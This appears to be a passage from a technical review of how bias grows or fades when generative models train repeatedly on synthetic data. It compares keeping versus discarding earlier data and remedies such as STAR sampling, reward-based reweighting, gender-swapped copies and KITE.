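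The origin of the bias probably matters more. A planted trait comes from a handful of examples, and restarting from the original model removes it from the weights, so it survives only as far as the new training data carry it. Associations between gender and work are common throughout the web text on which Qwen was pretrained, so a restart brings them back.

Experiments with repeated prompting fit this account. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025), a model generated new text from its earlier output without further training. Low initial gender bias rose by 36% towards the model's own level, and high initial bias fell by 26% towards it. For a trait like hopelessness, the model's own level is close to zero, so a planted trait would fade in the same way.

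In the biography results, however, the synthetic runs were not simply returning to the pretrained level, because the original Qwen model's gap of 10.32 points was lower than that of any later model in those runs. For attorneys, the original model had no gap. Training on human biographies created one of about 21 points, and incremental training on seeded text more than doubled it. The loop may have amplified an association the model learned in round 0. To separate the effects of round 0 from those of pretraining, researchers could plant a gender association that the pretrained model lacks, using as many biographies as Proskurina and colleagues did, and track it through the same loop.

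### What an accumulation run would add

Because both studies discarded earlier synthetic data, neither can show whether accumulation would slow the growth of a bias or reduce the influence of the starting weights. Proskurina and colleagues could test this by adding accumulation to both of their regimes. By round 5, the pool would hold 166,512 biographies, one sixth of them human.

In the human baseline, continued training on human text kept the gap between 11 and 13 points, so an accumulated pool that worked very well might keep it near that range. A gap of zero would be surprising, because every pool includes the original biographies, which have an uneven mix of men and women.

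Such a test would need to limit how much data the model trains on each round. With incremental fine-tuning on the whole pool, a model would train on the equivalent of 21 full sets of biographies by round 5, compared with six when old data are discarded. If repeated training on biographies erodes general knowledge, accumulation could lower MMLU scores faster than replacement, even if it controlled the gender gap. Drawing a fixed-size sample from the pool each round would avoid this problem.

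In the trait experiments, accumulation might do harm by making planted traits last, whereas most of them fade when old data are discarded. The original data there are the examples that planted the trait, and the pool would keep them. With 16 planting examples and 40 new answers per round, those examples would still make up 7% of the pool after five rounds, alongside the earliest answers, in which the trait may be strongest. A single accumulation run would be weak evidence, because the reruns show that the same planted model can lead to growth in the trait with one random seed and none with another.

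## Image datasets that grow with generated pictures

Adding generated images to a dataset can change who appears in it and how well later models perform on each group. Three studies of this reached different conclusions. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, saw men disappear from generated celebrity faces within ten rounds. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, found that some biases grew and others shrank, often with no clear trend. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, found that whether bias grew depended on the dataset and the classifier.

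The studies differ most in what happened to the real images.

| Study | Rounds | Real images in the pool | Balance at the start | Measure of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 10, or 4 on the hardest dataset | All of them, in every round | Even in one set of digits, uneven in another | Classifier accuracy across subgroups |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 | From 100% down to none, in steps of 20 points | About nine lighter-skinned people for every darker-skinned one | Gaps in image search, and clues to gender or skin tone in captions |
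| Wyllie and colleagues | 40 for digits, 5 to 10 for faces | None after round 0 in the main runs, half in others | Even or nearly even in two of four datasets | Group shares in generated images, and gaps in classifiers' predictions |

Only the first design resembles accumulation, and even that one discards old synthetic data.

### Keeping the originals and the last three batches

Zhang and colleagues trained a new image generator from scratch in each round, using the original images plus a queue of images generated in the three most recent rounds. They then trained several classifiers on the enlarged dataset. To keep out poor images, they proposed asking people to spot obvious fakes, or scoring images with the previous round's classifier and CLIP, a model that matches images to text. A classifier can affect the next dataset only through this scoring.

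Discarding old batches changes the long-run result. If each batch is as large as the original dataset, a quarter of the pool is real from round 3 onwards. In the earlier worked example, the real data had a lean of 0.60 and every model added 0.02. With the same values, this queue would give the pool a lean of 0.646 after ten rounds, slightly worse than the 0.640 under full accumulation. But the lean could never exceed 0.66, which full accumulation passes in round 30.

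The first dataset was Colorized MNIST, which contains handwritten digits in red, green or blue, with each colour treated as a subgroup. Most classifiers became more accurate over ten rounds, and their accuracy became slightly more even across colours. This happened whether or not the colours were evenly spread over the digits at the start, so the initial bias did not grow much.

Accuracy on the worst-served subgroups was less stable. When colours were evenly distributed, it rose for two large networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and fell for smaller ones. When they were unevenly distributed, it fell for VGG-19 and rose for the smaller AlexNet.

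### Smaller gaps, worse classifiers

The second dataset, CIFAR-20/100, has 20 classes that each combine five similar kinds of object, such as five kinds of tree. The classifiers learned only the 20 classes, and the researchers compared their accuracy on the five kinds within each.

The three main fairness scores compare accuracy between subgroups. Equality of opportunity is 1 minus the average difference in accuracy between pairs of subgroups, and maximum disparity is the largest such difference. Disparate impact is 1 minus the average amount by which the ratio of two subgroups' accuracies differs from 1.

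These scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose a classifier's accuracy falls from 60% to 40% on one subgroup and from 40% to 25% on another. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 15, so equality of opportunity improves from 0.80 to 0.85. But the ratio of the higher accuracy to the lower grows from 1.5 to 1.6, which worsens disparate impact from 0.50 to 0.40.

LeNet, the smallest classifier, lost up to 20% of its accuracy over ten rounds, while its equality of opportunity improved and its disparate impact worsened. The improvement in equality of opportunity was misleading in the same way as the shrinking gap in the mathematics test by Wang, Cai and colleagues.

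Equality of opportunity and maximum disparity improved for all the classifiers trained from scratch. Classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell faster and more of them became less fair. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretrained models are more susceptible to bias from the generated data. Pretrained models may instead have declined faster because they had more accuracy to lose when poor images were added. The generated images were poor from the start. The first CIFAR generator had an FID of 249, and later ones scored between 211 and 233. The results may therefore reflect the effect of adding poor images more than the effect of repeating the loop.

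The third dataset, Hard ImageNet, has 15 classes that can often be guessed from the background. The generator was a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. Accuracy tended to fall over four rounds, although some smaller classifiers improved at first. The researchers also masked the object in each test photo to see whether the classifiers could still name it from the background. All of them did worse at this in later rounds. This may mean they relied less on the background, which would be an improvement, or only that they were getting worse in general.

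### A formula for the growth of bias

To explain these mixed results, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that each round multiplies a model's bias B by a factor A:

B_(t+1) = A_t × B_t,

A_t = (1 − γ)[1 + δ_D + δ_Q(1 − q_t) + δ_U u_t].

Here γ is the classifier's ability to resist bias, δ_D reflects the biases in the dataset, q_t is the quality of the generated images (1 is best), and u_t is how strongly the generator favours common kinds of image. The constants δ_Q and δ_U set how much q_t and u_t matter. With γ = 0.1, for example, bias shrinks to 57% of its starting level in ten rounds if the term in square brackets equals 1.05, and more than doubles if it equals 1.2.

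The researchers did not estimate any of these quantities, so the formula can fit almost any result after the fact. They suggest that larger networks have a higher γ, but VGG-19 did worse than AlexNet on the unevenly coloured digits. The formula also implies that a model with no bias can never acquire one, because zero times any factor is zero. It has no term for the share of real images, so it can't predict what accumulation would change.

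### One replacement step

Chen and colleagues replaced real images in a dataset with generated ones instead of accumulating both. They did this once and never trained a second generator on the result. Replacing 80% of the images left the same share of real images as an accumulated pool has in round 4, but accumulation would have kept every original image.

One study took 2,772,289 captioned images from the web and replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of them with images that Stable Diffusion generated from the original captions. It trained OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, on each dataset and averaged the results of three runs. OpenCLIP's ability to find the right image for a caption barely changed, even when no real images were left.

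In image search, the model's age bias increased, its gender bias decreased, and its skin-tone bias stayed the same. But age bias decreased on another measure, which compares how tightly the model clusters images of each group. Half of the results showed no clear trend.

The team also trained two captioning models, ClipCap and a standard Transformer, on COCO, a smaller set of everyday photos. They removed openly gendered or racial words from the captions and checked how well a classifier could still guess the pictured person's gender or skin tone. The leakage scores below show how much better the classifier guessed from the models' captions than from human captions. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human ones, and higher is better.

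| Generated images | Skin-tone leakage, ClipCap | Gender leakage, ClipCap | Gender leakage, Transformer | CIDEr, ClipCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 105.0 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 105.1 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 104.5 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 104.1 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 102.4 |
| 100% | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 84.6 |

Skin-tone leakage nearly tripled for ClipCap, but for the Transformer it started and ended at 2.2. The Transformer's gender leakage doubled with the first 20% of generated images, then fell below its starting level. Caption quality hardly changed until the last real images were gone, so keeping a fifth of the originals preserved quality but did not keep the bias scores steady.

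Chen and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why bias did not consistently increase. The original datasets were already heavily biased, so adding images with similar biases would change little. Stable Diffusion also often blurred faces, which may have hidden the features a model would use to tell men from women or old from young. If so, bias could increase with a better generator.

The captions probably also limited the damage. A caption that mentions a woman will usually produce a picture of a woman, so the original human-written captions still largely determined who appeared. The dataset was less than a hundredth the size of the one used to train the original CLIP, so the result may not hold at that scale.

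### Who disappears over many rounds

Wyllie and colleagues generated images without captions that would keep the mix of people constant. They trained a series of variational autoencoders, each on images generated by the previous one. They also trained a series of classifiers, each on the newest images with labels from the previous classifier. Separate classifiers, trained on the real data, estimated each group's share of 1,000 generated images per round.

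Men made up 42% of the original CelebA photographs but eventually 0% of the generated faces. The autoencoders that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on CelebA still produced both men and women when data accumulated, although nobody reported the proportions.

The larger group doesn't always take over. Slightly over half of the CelebA faces had the label "attractive", but the generated faces drifted towards "unattractive". In a set of red and green digits, the images gradually came to resemble an 8, so the class of digits from 5 to 9 came to dominate while the two colours stayed roughly balanced. Wyllie and colleagues often chose which class to call "beneficial", and in CelebA which group to call "majoritized", after seeing the chain's outcome. The experiments therefore show that a group can vanish, but not that the loop tends to favour groups with an existing social advantage.

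A balanced start did not prevent unfairness either. To isolate the effect of labels, the team kept the first generator and chained only the classifiers. On the red and green digits, which had equal numbers of each colour and class, accuracy fell by at least 10% over 40 rounds. The equalized-odds gap, which is the larger of the differences between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates, rose to over 0.2. On FairFace, a set of faces with similar numbers from seven racial groups, accuracy in predicting gender fell from 57% to chance within ten rounds. (The racial comparisons on FairFace are less reliable, because the classifier that assigned race was about 80% accurate for white faces and 45% for the others.)

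A developer could easily miss this decline. When the researchers scored each digit classifier against its predecessor's labels instead of the true ones, it looked almost perfectly accurate, and its equalized-odds gap stayed below 0.06 on average.

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found similar shifts in generated chest X-rays when each round's synthetic images replaced the previous training data. After four rounds, the male share had risen from 53% to 70%, and the ages had narrowed towards about 60. Generating more synthetic images per round did not help, but making 25% to 75% of each training set real reduced both shifts. These results support keeping a large share of real images, but they do not test accumulation, because no run kept synthetic images from earlier rounds.

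The generator's design may cause part of the shift. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) reports experiments with diffusion models trained on a set of digits that was 90% sixes and 10% nines. A small model roughly reproduced those proportions, while deeper ones produced too many sixes after a single round of training. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that changing the settings used to generate images can also raise or lower bias, without retraining.

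A category's share of the output can stay stable while its most typical examples become rarer. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained a generator on small sets of clothing pictures, mixing fresh real images with output from the previous round. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled over a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Other items had drifted across the classifier's boundary and were counted as bags. A count of women's faces could stay level in the same way while the faces became less realistic or less varied.

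### Real images and resampling

Wyllie and colleagues also ran the digit experiments with half real and half synthetic data. In the chain of classifiers, accuracy stayed close to 93% for 40 rounds, and the equalized-odds gap stayed at roughly 0.03 or less. The real data slowed the damage considerably, even though the researchers skewed it to match the previous classifier's predictions, imitating the way users leave when a model works badly for them.

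In another test, Wyllie and colleagues varied the synthetic share of the generators' training images from 0% to 90%. More synthetic images generally meant lower accuracy and larger gaps. Accuracy fell somewhat even at 0%, because each classifier still learned from its predecessor's labels. Keeping real images therefore doesn't fully protect a dataset if models repeatedly relabel them. The synthetic images always came from the newest generator, and the researchers note that a pool with older images might degrade less.

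Wyllie and colleagues base their remedy on "algorithmic reparation", a framework that Davis, Williams and Yang proposed in 2021. Under this framework, developers should favour groups that have suffered discrimination, rather than only equalizing error rates, and consider whether to use a model at all. Wyllie and colleagues simulate one small part of this with STAR, a sampling method designed to fill each training batch with equal numbers of examples from every combination of group and class.

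For the red and green digits, each batch has 256 images, with a quota of 64 for each of the four combinations. STAR draws 320 images, 25% more than it needs, takes up to 64 of each combination, and fills any remaining places at random. A combination that makes up 15% of the images accounts for 48 of the 320, so its share of the batch rises to about 19%. If the next generator reproduced that mix exactly, the share would reach 23% in the following round and 25% in the one after.

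The loop then increases the small group's share as long as the generator loses less than a fifth of the group each round, because the extra draws raise that share by about a quarter per round. The extra draws can't restore a group that has disappeared from the generator's output.

In the chain of classifiers, STAR reduced unfairness on both sets of digits and on CelebA but not on FairFace, where the first generator produced too few non-white faces to sample. When the generators also formed a chain, applying STAR to them preserved the balance of groups and classes better than applying it to the classifiers, though it sometimes lowered accuracy. Classifiers trained on equal batches can still look unfair by other measures. On the red and green digits, the equalized-odds gap began to rise after round 15 because the original labels favoured the green digits and STAR was moving the classifiers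 away from those labels.

With half real data, applying STAR to the classifiers worked better. The classifiers' predictions determined which real images entered the next pool, so fairer classifiers brought in a more balanced set, which protected every group in the generator's output. Full accumulation would let a sampler like STAR draw on the original images of a shrinking group in every round, but none of the three 2024 studies combined full accumulation with this kind of sampling.

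## Accumulation beside remedies that target the bias

Accumulation keeps every item, whichever group or viewpoint it favours, so it needs no group labels. But to move a model away from a biased dataset, a developer has to select or change the data with the bias in mind, as Wyllie and colleagues did when they drew equal numbers of images from each group. Wang, Cai and colleagues designed a method of this kind for text and compared it with accumulation.

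### Selecting among candidate answers

Their method, reward-based reweighting, changes how the developer builds each synthetic dataset. On the news task it has four steps:

1. The current model writes four candidate continuations for each right-leaning prompt, and a few more for each left-leaning one.
2. A fixed rule gives every candidate a reward.
3. For right-leaning prompts, the developer keeps the best candidate for each prompt, then draws a random subset of these to fill a quota.
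4. For left-leaning prompts, the developer keeps the best candidate for each prompt, then the second best, and so on until that group's larger quota is nearly full. A random draw fills the last places.

The reward is

R = quality + 3 × similarity.

Quality is a fluency score between 0 and 1, based on the gibberish detector. Similarity is +1 if the candidate is close enough in content to the journalist's real continuation, and −1 otherwise. The team treats similar content as a sign that the candidate keeps the original article's slant.

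Quality adds at most 1 to a candidate's score, so any candidate that passes the test of similarity to the original ranks above any that fails. Quality affects the order only among candidates with the same similarity result. For example, a fluent candidate that fails the test might score 0.9 − 3 = −2.1, while a clumsy one that passes might score 0.3 + 3 = 3.3. Any similarity weight above 0.5 would produce the same ranking.

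The quotas do more than restore balance. With A right-leaning and D left-leaning prompts, the published algorithm takes A/4 + D items from the right-leaning prompts and the rest from the left-leaning ones. For 5,000 items per round, that gives:

| Round | Left-leaning share of prompts | Candidates per left-leaning prompt | Left-leaning share after reweighting | Left-leaning share under accumulation |
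|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 6 | 49.5% | 37% |
| 2 | 28% | 6 | 54% | 34% |
| 3 | 22% | 7 | 58.5% | 31% |

So the more left-leaning readers leave, the more left-leaning text the next model gets. (The formula may lack a pair of brackets. If the quarter applies to both groups, the left-leaning share is 75% in every round.)

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the team compared reweighting, accumulation and three simpler ways of selecting candidates. Reweighting limited the political lean most, under both retraining and incremental fine-tuning. The paper shows this result only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

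One of the simpler methods kept the best candidate for every prompt without changing the group mix. Reweighting did better, which suggests that the quotas helped. But no run used the quotas with randomly chosen candidates, and holding the mix at 40% left-leaning had made no visible difference to Llama 2. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from the quotas rather than the reward.

Another of the simpler methods did use the political classifier. It accepted a candidate if its scores for slant, fluency, similarity and sentiment added up to more than zero. A slanted candidate could still pass by scoring well on the other three.

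The similarity score is a more serious limitation because it requires the true continuation of every prompt. The developer has these continuations on the news task, where the prompts come from published articles, but a company that fine-tunes on customer questions usually has only its own model's answers. A developer who has the human text could train on it directly, which is the real-data baseline. The method needs new human text in every round, so in this respect it depends on real data more than accumulation does.

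### When a group disappears

Reweighting did worse than accumulation on the creative-writing task, possibly because it had too few creative prompts to sample. If their number fell in equal steps, the second-to-last dataset had 100 of them, and the algorithm would need to draw 1,425 of its 2,000 items from those to fill its quota, or about 14 answers to each prompt. In the last round there were none left, so extra sampling could not restore them, while the accumulated pool still held the earlier ones.

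### Preference training and a second model

Wang, Cai and colleagues also tried changing the training method. In a preliminary experiment on the news task, they used DPO instead of imitation.

| Loop | Right-lean score, round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Text quality, rounds 0 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant mix, reused prompts | 0.631 | 0.661 | 0.676 | 0.646 | 2.28, 2.56 |
| Shifting mix, incremental | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.613 | 2.28, 2.50 |
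| Shifting mix, retraining | 0.631 | 0.639 | 0.629 | 0.625 | 2.28, 2.44 |

With a shifting mix, the lean fell by 1.8 points under incremental training and 0.6 under retraining, though with about 1,000 test articles, both changes could be due to chance. Still, the lean did not grow, whereas under imitation it had risen by 9 to 15 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Text quality also improved.

This seems to contradict *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, where incremental DPO strengthened some traits, but in that paper the trait distinguished the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Preference training can therefore amplify or reduce a bias, depending on how the developer builds the pairs.

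In another experiment, the team split the prompts between Qwen2.5-1.5B and an outside model, Llama 3.1 8B, then trained Qwen on the responses. When each model generated half the data, Qwen's bias still rose, but more slowly than when it trained only on its own output. At a ratio of 0.2, the bias stopped rising.

The paper is inconsistent about what the ratio measures. The wording suggests it is the outside model's share of the data. But then Qwen would have written 80% of the data at a ratio of 0.2, and the lean should have grown almost as fast as with no outside text. The team's conclusion that the share of self-generated data drives the growth makes sense only if 0.2 is Qwen's share.

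On that reading, the result matches the earlier worked example, because a fixed outside model acts like preserved data with a constant lean. If its output leans 0.60 and Qwen adds 0.02 per round, the pool's lean can't exceed 0.62 when the outside model supplies half the pool, or 0.605 when it supplies 80%. The loop then settles near the outside model's lean, which may not be neutral either.

### Gender-swapped copies

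Contrastive augmentation changes the data more directly. For each text about a female nurse, the developer adds a matching one about a male nurse. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* tests this on instructions that Google's Gemma-2-2b-it wrote over three generations, without retraining. The researchers started with 50 instructions, such as a request to describe a nurse's responsibilities. The model wrote five new instructions from each, then five from each of those, reaching 6,250 in the third generation.

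They compared four strategies: no intervention, adding gender-swapped copies, filtering out strongly stereotyped instructions, and, as a control, adding neutral instructions to match the size of the swapped dataset. They ran each at three levels of initial bias.

Without intervention, bias drifted towards a level that depended on the measure. One measure counted an instruction as biased if its embedding (a numerical representation of its meaning) was much closer to one gender's typical instructions than to the other's. The researchers put the level for this measure at 0.11 to 0.13, although the sequence that started highest was still at 0.203 after three generations. Another measure, which counted stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs, rose from 0.20 to 0.34 in the least biased set and stayed near 0.54 in the most biased, so its level looks much higher.

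To compare the strategies, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict gender from the instructions and measured the difference between its probabilities for "male" and "female".

| Strategy | Low initial bias | Medium | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.424 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.207 |
| Gender-swapped copies | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| Filter | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.057 | 0.192 |
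| Added neutral instructions | 0.424 | 0.124 | 0.108 | 0.219 |

Swapping reduced the average by 91%. About three quarters of that drop came from the sets with low initial bias, and the reduction was only 32% in the most biased sets. The filter had inconsistent effects and nearly doubled the score at the medium level.

The embedding measure looked worse with swapped copies than without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers argue that swapping creates two distinct but balanced clusters of text, which increases measured separation without making the classifier favour either gender.

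That explanation is plausible, but it also exposes a weakness in the classifier score. Without intervention, the most stereotyped starting set had the lowest score, which is odd for a measure of stereotyping. The score seems mainly to reflect whether the data contain equal amounts of male and female text, which swapping guarantees. The 91% therefore shows that the method balances the data. The experiment did not test whether a language model trained on those data would write less stereotyped text.

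Swapping also works only where a clear opposite exists. A developer can turn "he" into "she" in most job descriptions, but can't produce the right-wing version of a news report by replacing a few words.

### Aiming new data at weaknesses

An experiment on output quality shows what targeted selection can add to accumulation. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems and estimated its mastery of individual skills. Strong skills, such as handling money, improved, while weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling, got worse. An average score would hide most of this, just as average accuracy can hide a growing gap between groups of people.

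Their method, KITE, directs each round's new data at the weak skills:

1. The developer tests the current model on its training problems, each tagged with the skills it requires. A statistical model from educational testing assumes that someone with all the required skills answers correctly 90% of the time, and anyone else 10%. From the pattern of answers it estimates which skills the model lacks.
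2. The model writes 2,000 new questions aimed at those skills. The sampling method boosts less likely words, so that the questions don't all follow the same template.
3. The model answers each question ten times. The developer discards the fifth of questions on which plausible answers agree most and the fifth on which they agree least, then chooses 500 of the rest.
4. An outside model, GPT-5-mini, supplies or checks the answers.
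5. The developer adds the 500 items to the pool and fine-tunes the original base model on all of it.

The last step is to accumulate data and retrain. Luo and colleagues gave the competing synthetic-data methods the same growing data pool and the same outside checker. The table shows average accuracy on four reasoning tests after five rounds. Self-Instruct is an older method that generates new tasks without targeting weaknesses.

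| Model | Before training | Human data only | Self-Instruct | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.1% | 71.9% | 71.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.5% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.3% | 47.5% | 46.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.5% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2% | 58.5% | 57.6% | 59.2% |

For every model, accumulating untargeted synthetic data was worse than using the human data alone. KITE beat human data by a small but consistent 0.7 to 1.0 points. Accuracy in a nine-round run kept rising by smaller and smaller amounts. Without the targeting of weak skills, Llama-3-8B's average fell to 43.2%, slightly below its level before any training.

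Luo and colleagues use the least-squares model from the early theory to explain why varied data is valuable. If synthetic inputs vary too little in one direction, the error in that direction grows in inverse proportion to the variance. If one of 20 independent inputs has only a tenth of its proper variance, the avoidable error rises by 45%.

Two details weaken the comparison. The human-data models were trained on fewer examples because nothing was added to their pool. For two of the five models, one rival method's scores match the human-data scores to two decimal places on all four tests, which suggests a mistake in the results.

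KITE also depends on GPT-5-mini for correct answers, so its training loop receives outside information. Luo and colleagues measured accuracy, not social or political bias. Developers cannot check the slant of a news story against a known correct answer, as they can with a mathematics problem. They could adapt the method by treating groups as skills, but would need a trustworthy measure of how well the model serves each group.

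### What each method costs

| Method | Information the developer needs | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | None about the bias | Storing all data and training on a growing pool |
| Reward-based reweighting | Group labels for prompts, a reward, true continuations | Generating and scoring extra candidates |
| Gender-swapped copies | Which texts mention gender, and a valid swap | Writing copies and training on up to twice the data |
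| KITE | Skill labels and a reliable answer checker | Writing, answering and checking new questions, plus a growing pool |

Reweighting probably needs less computing power than accumulation. Over three rounds of the news task, its quotas imply generating and scoring about 54,500 extra continuations, while accumulation adds 150,000 training examples, counting repeats. Training on a text also usually takes more computation than generating one of the same length. In KITE, fine-tuning took 78% of the running time, generating questions 10% and selecting them 12%.

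Errors in the reward can be a bigger problem than the computing required. Suppose four candidates are equally good and the judge's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The winner is then overrated by 1.03 points on average, and with 32 candidates by 2.07. With more candidates, there are more chances for an error to decide which one wins. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) reports this problem in models that judge their own answers, where bias in their own favour could increase with the number of candidates. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) finds that models which reward themselves give too much credit to confident mistakes, and that this error compounds over training. Combining the rewards of several different models reduced the error.

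An outside verifier helps only if it is accurate. In Yi and colleagues' analysis, a strongly biased verifier makes the model worse, and generating more synthetic data does not remove the error the verifier introduces. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* examines the risk that people select data badly on purpose.

Even accurate selection can backfire when models train on each other's output. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, trained two image generators together, selecting warm-toned pictures for one and cool-toned pictures for the other. When at most 30% of the warm model's synthetic data came from the cool one, adding 2,000 selected pictures per round made its output warmer. In a setting with a larger share, the same addition made its output less warm. Real images made up at least 40% of the warm model's training data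 throughout but did not prevent this reversal.

Their theoretical example of a reversal is less convincing. With the numbers they chose, each exchange between the two models multiplies part of any deviation by about −1.6, so the pair would never settle at the point where the reversal occurs.

Group labels carry a risk of their own. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated a medical classifier for two groups, without a training loop. They weighted each record by

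w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome),

which makes group and outcome look unrelated. One group made up 20% of patients and had the condition more often, at 13.5% against 10%. The formula gives that group's positive cases a weight of about 0.79, so the classifier learned to find fewer of them. It missed about 82 more cases per 10,000 members of the group. The gap in missed cases between the groups narrowed, but roughly three quarters of the improvement came from serving the smaller group worse. Overall accuracy barely changed. The benefit of weighting also depends strongly on which fairness measure the developer chooses, as Saini (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, found on eleven datasets.

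Finally, weighting adds sampling error. If a group supplies 20% of 1,000 items and the developer weights it up to 50%, estimates from the weighted data are about as precise as estimates from 640 unweighted items. If the group supplies only 5%, the equivalent is about 190 unweighted items. Generating many answers to a few prompts has a similar effect, because an oddity in one prompt appears in all of its answers.

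### Combinations with accumulation

Researchers have tested few of these methods with a growing pool. KITE combines accumulation with targeted selection, but only for accuracy. Taori and Hashimoto combined a growing pool with overfitting, but their pool also received fresh human text. Qiao and colleagues proved that selection towards a narrow target can destroy variety even when all the real data stay in the pool.

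Wang, Cai and colleagues tested accumulation and reweighting separately. Their published code lists accumulation among the loop designs, runs the selection methods from separate scripts, and lists no setting that combines the two. They also did not include accumulation in their preference-training or mixed-model runs.

In the earlier worked example, the original data lean 0.60 and each model adds 0.02. Suppose the developer now selects every new batch so that it leans exactly 0.50 before adding it to the pool. The pool's lean falls to 0.525 after three rounds and 0.509 after ten, compared with 0.622 and 0.640 under accumulation alone. Replacing the old data with the selected batch would bring the training data to 0.50 in the first round, so accumulation slows the correction. It also slows the damage from a faulty selection rule, because the data already in the pool dilute the biased batches.

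The delay also helps because selection can counter a steady shift but adds random error, the kind of error that accumulation dilutes best. On the creative-writing task, a combined method would have kept the 400 original creative examples, so they could have been given extra weight after the last creative prompt was gone.
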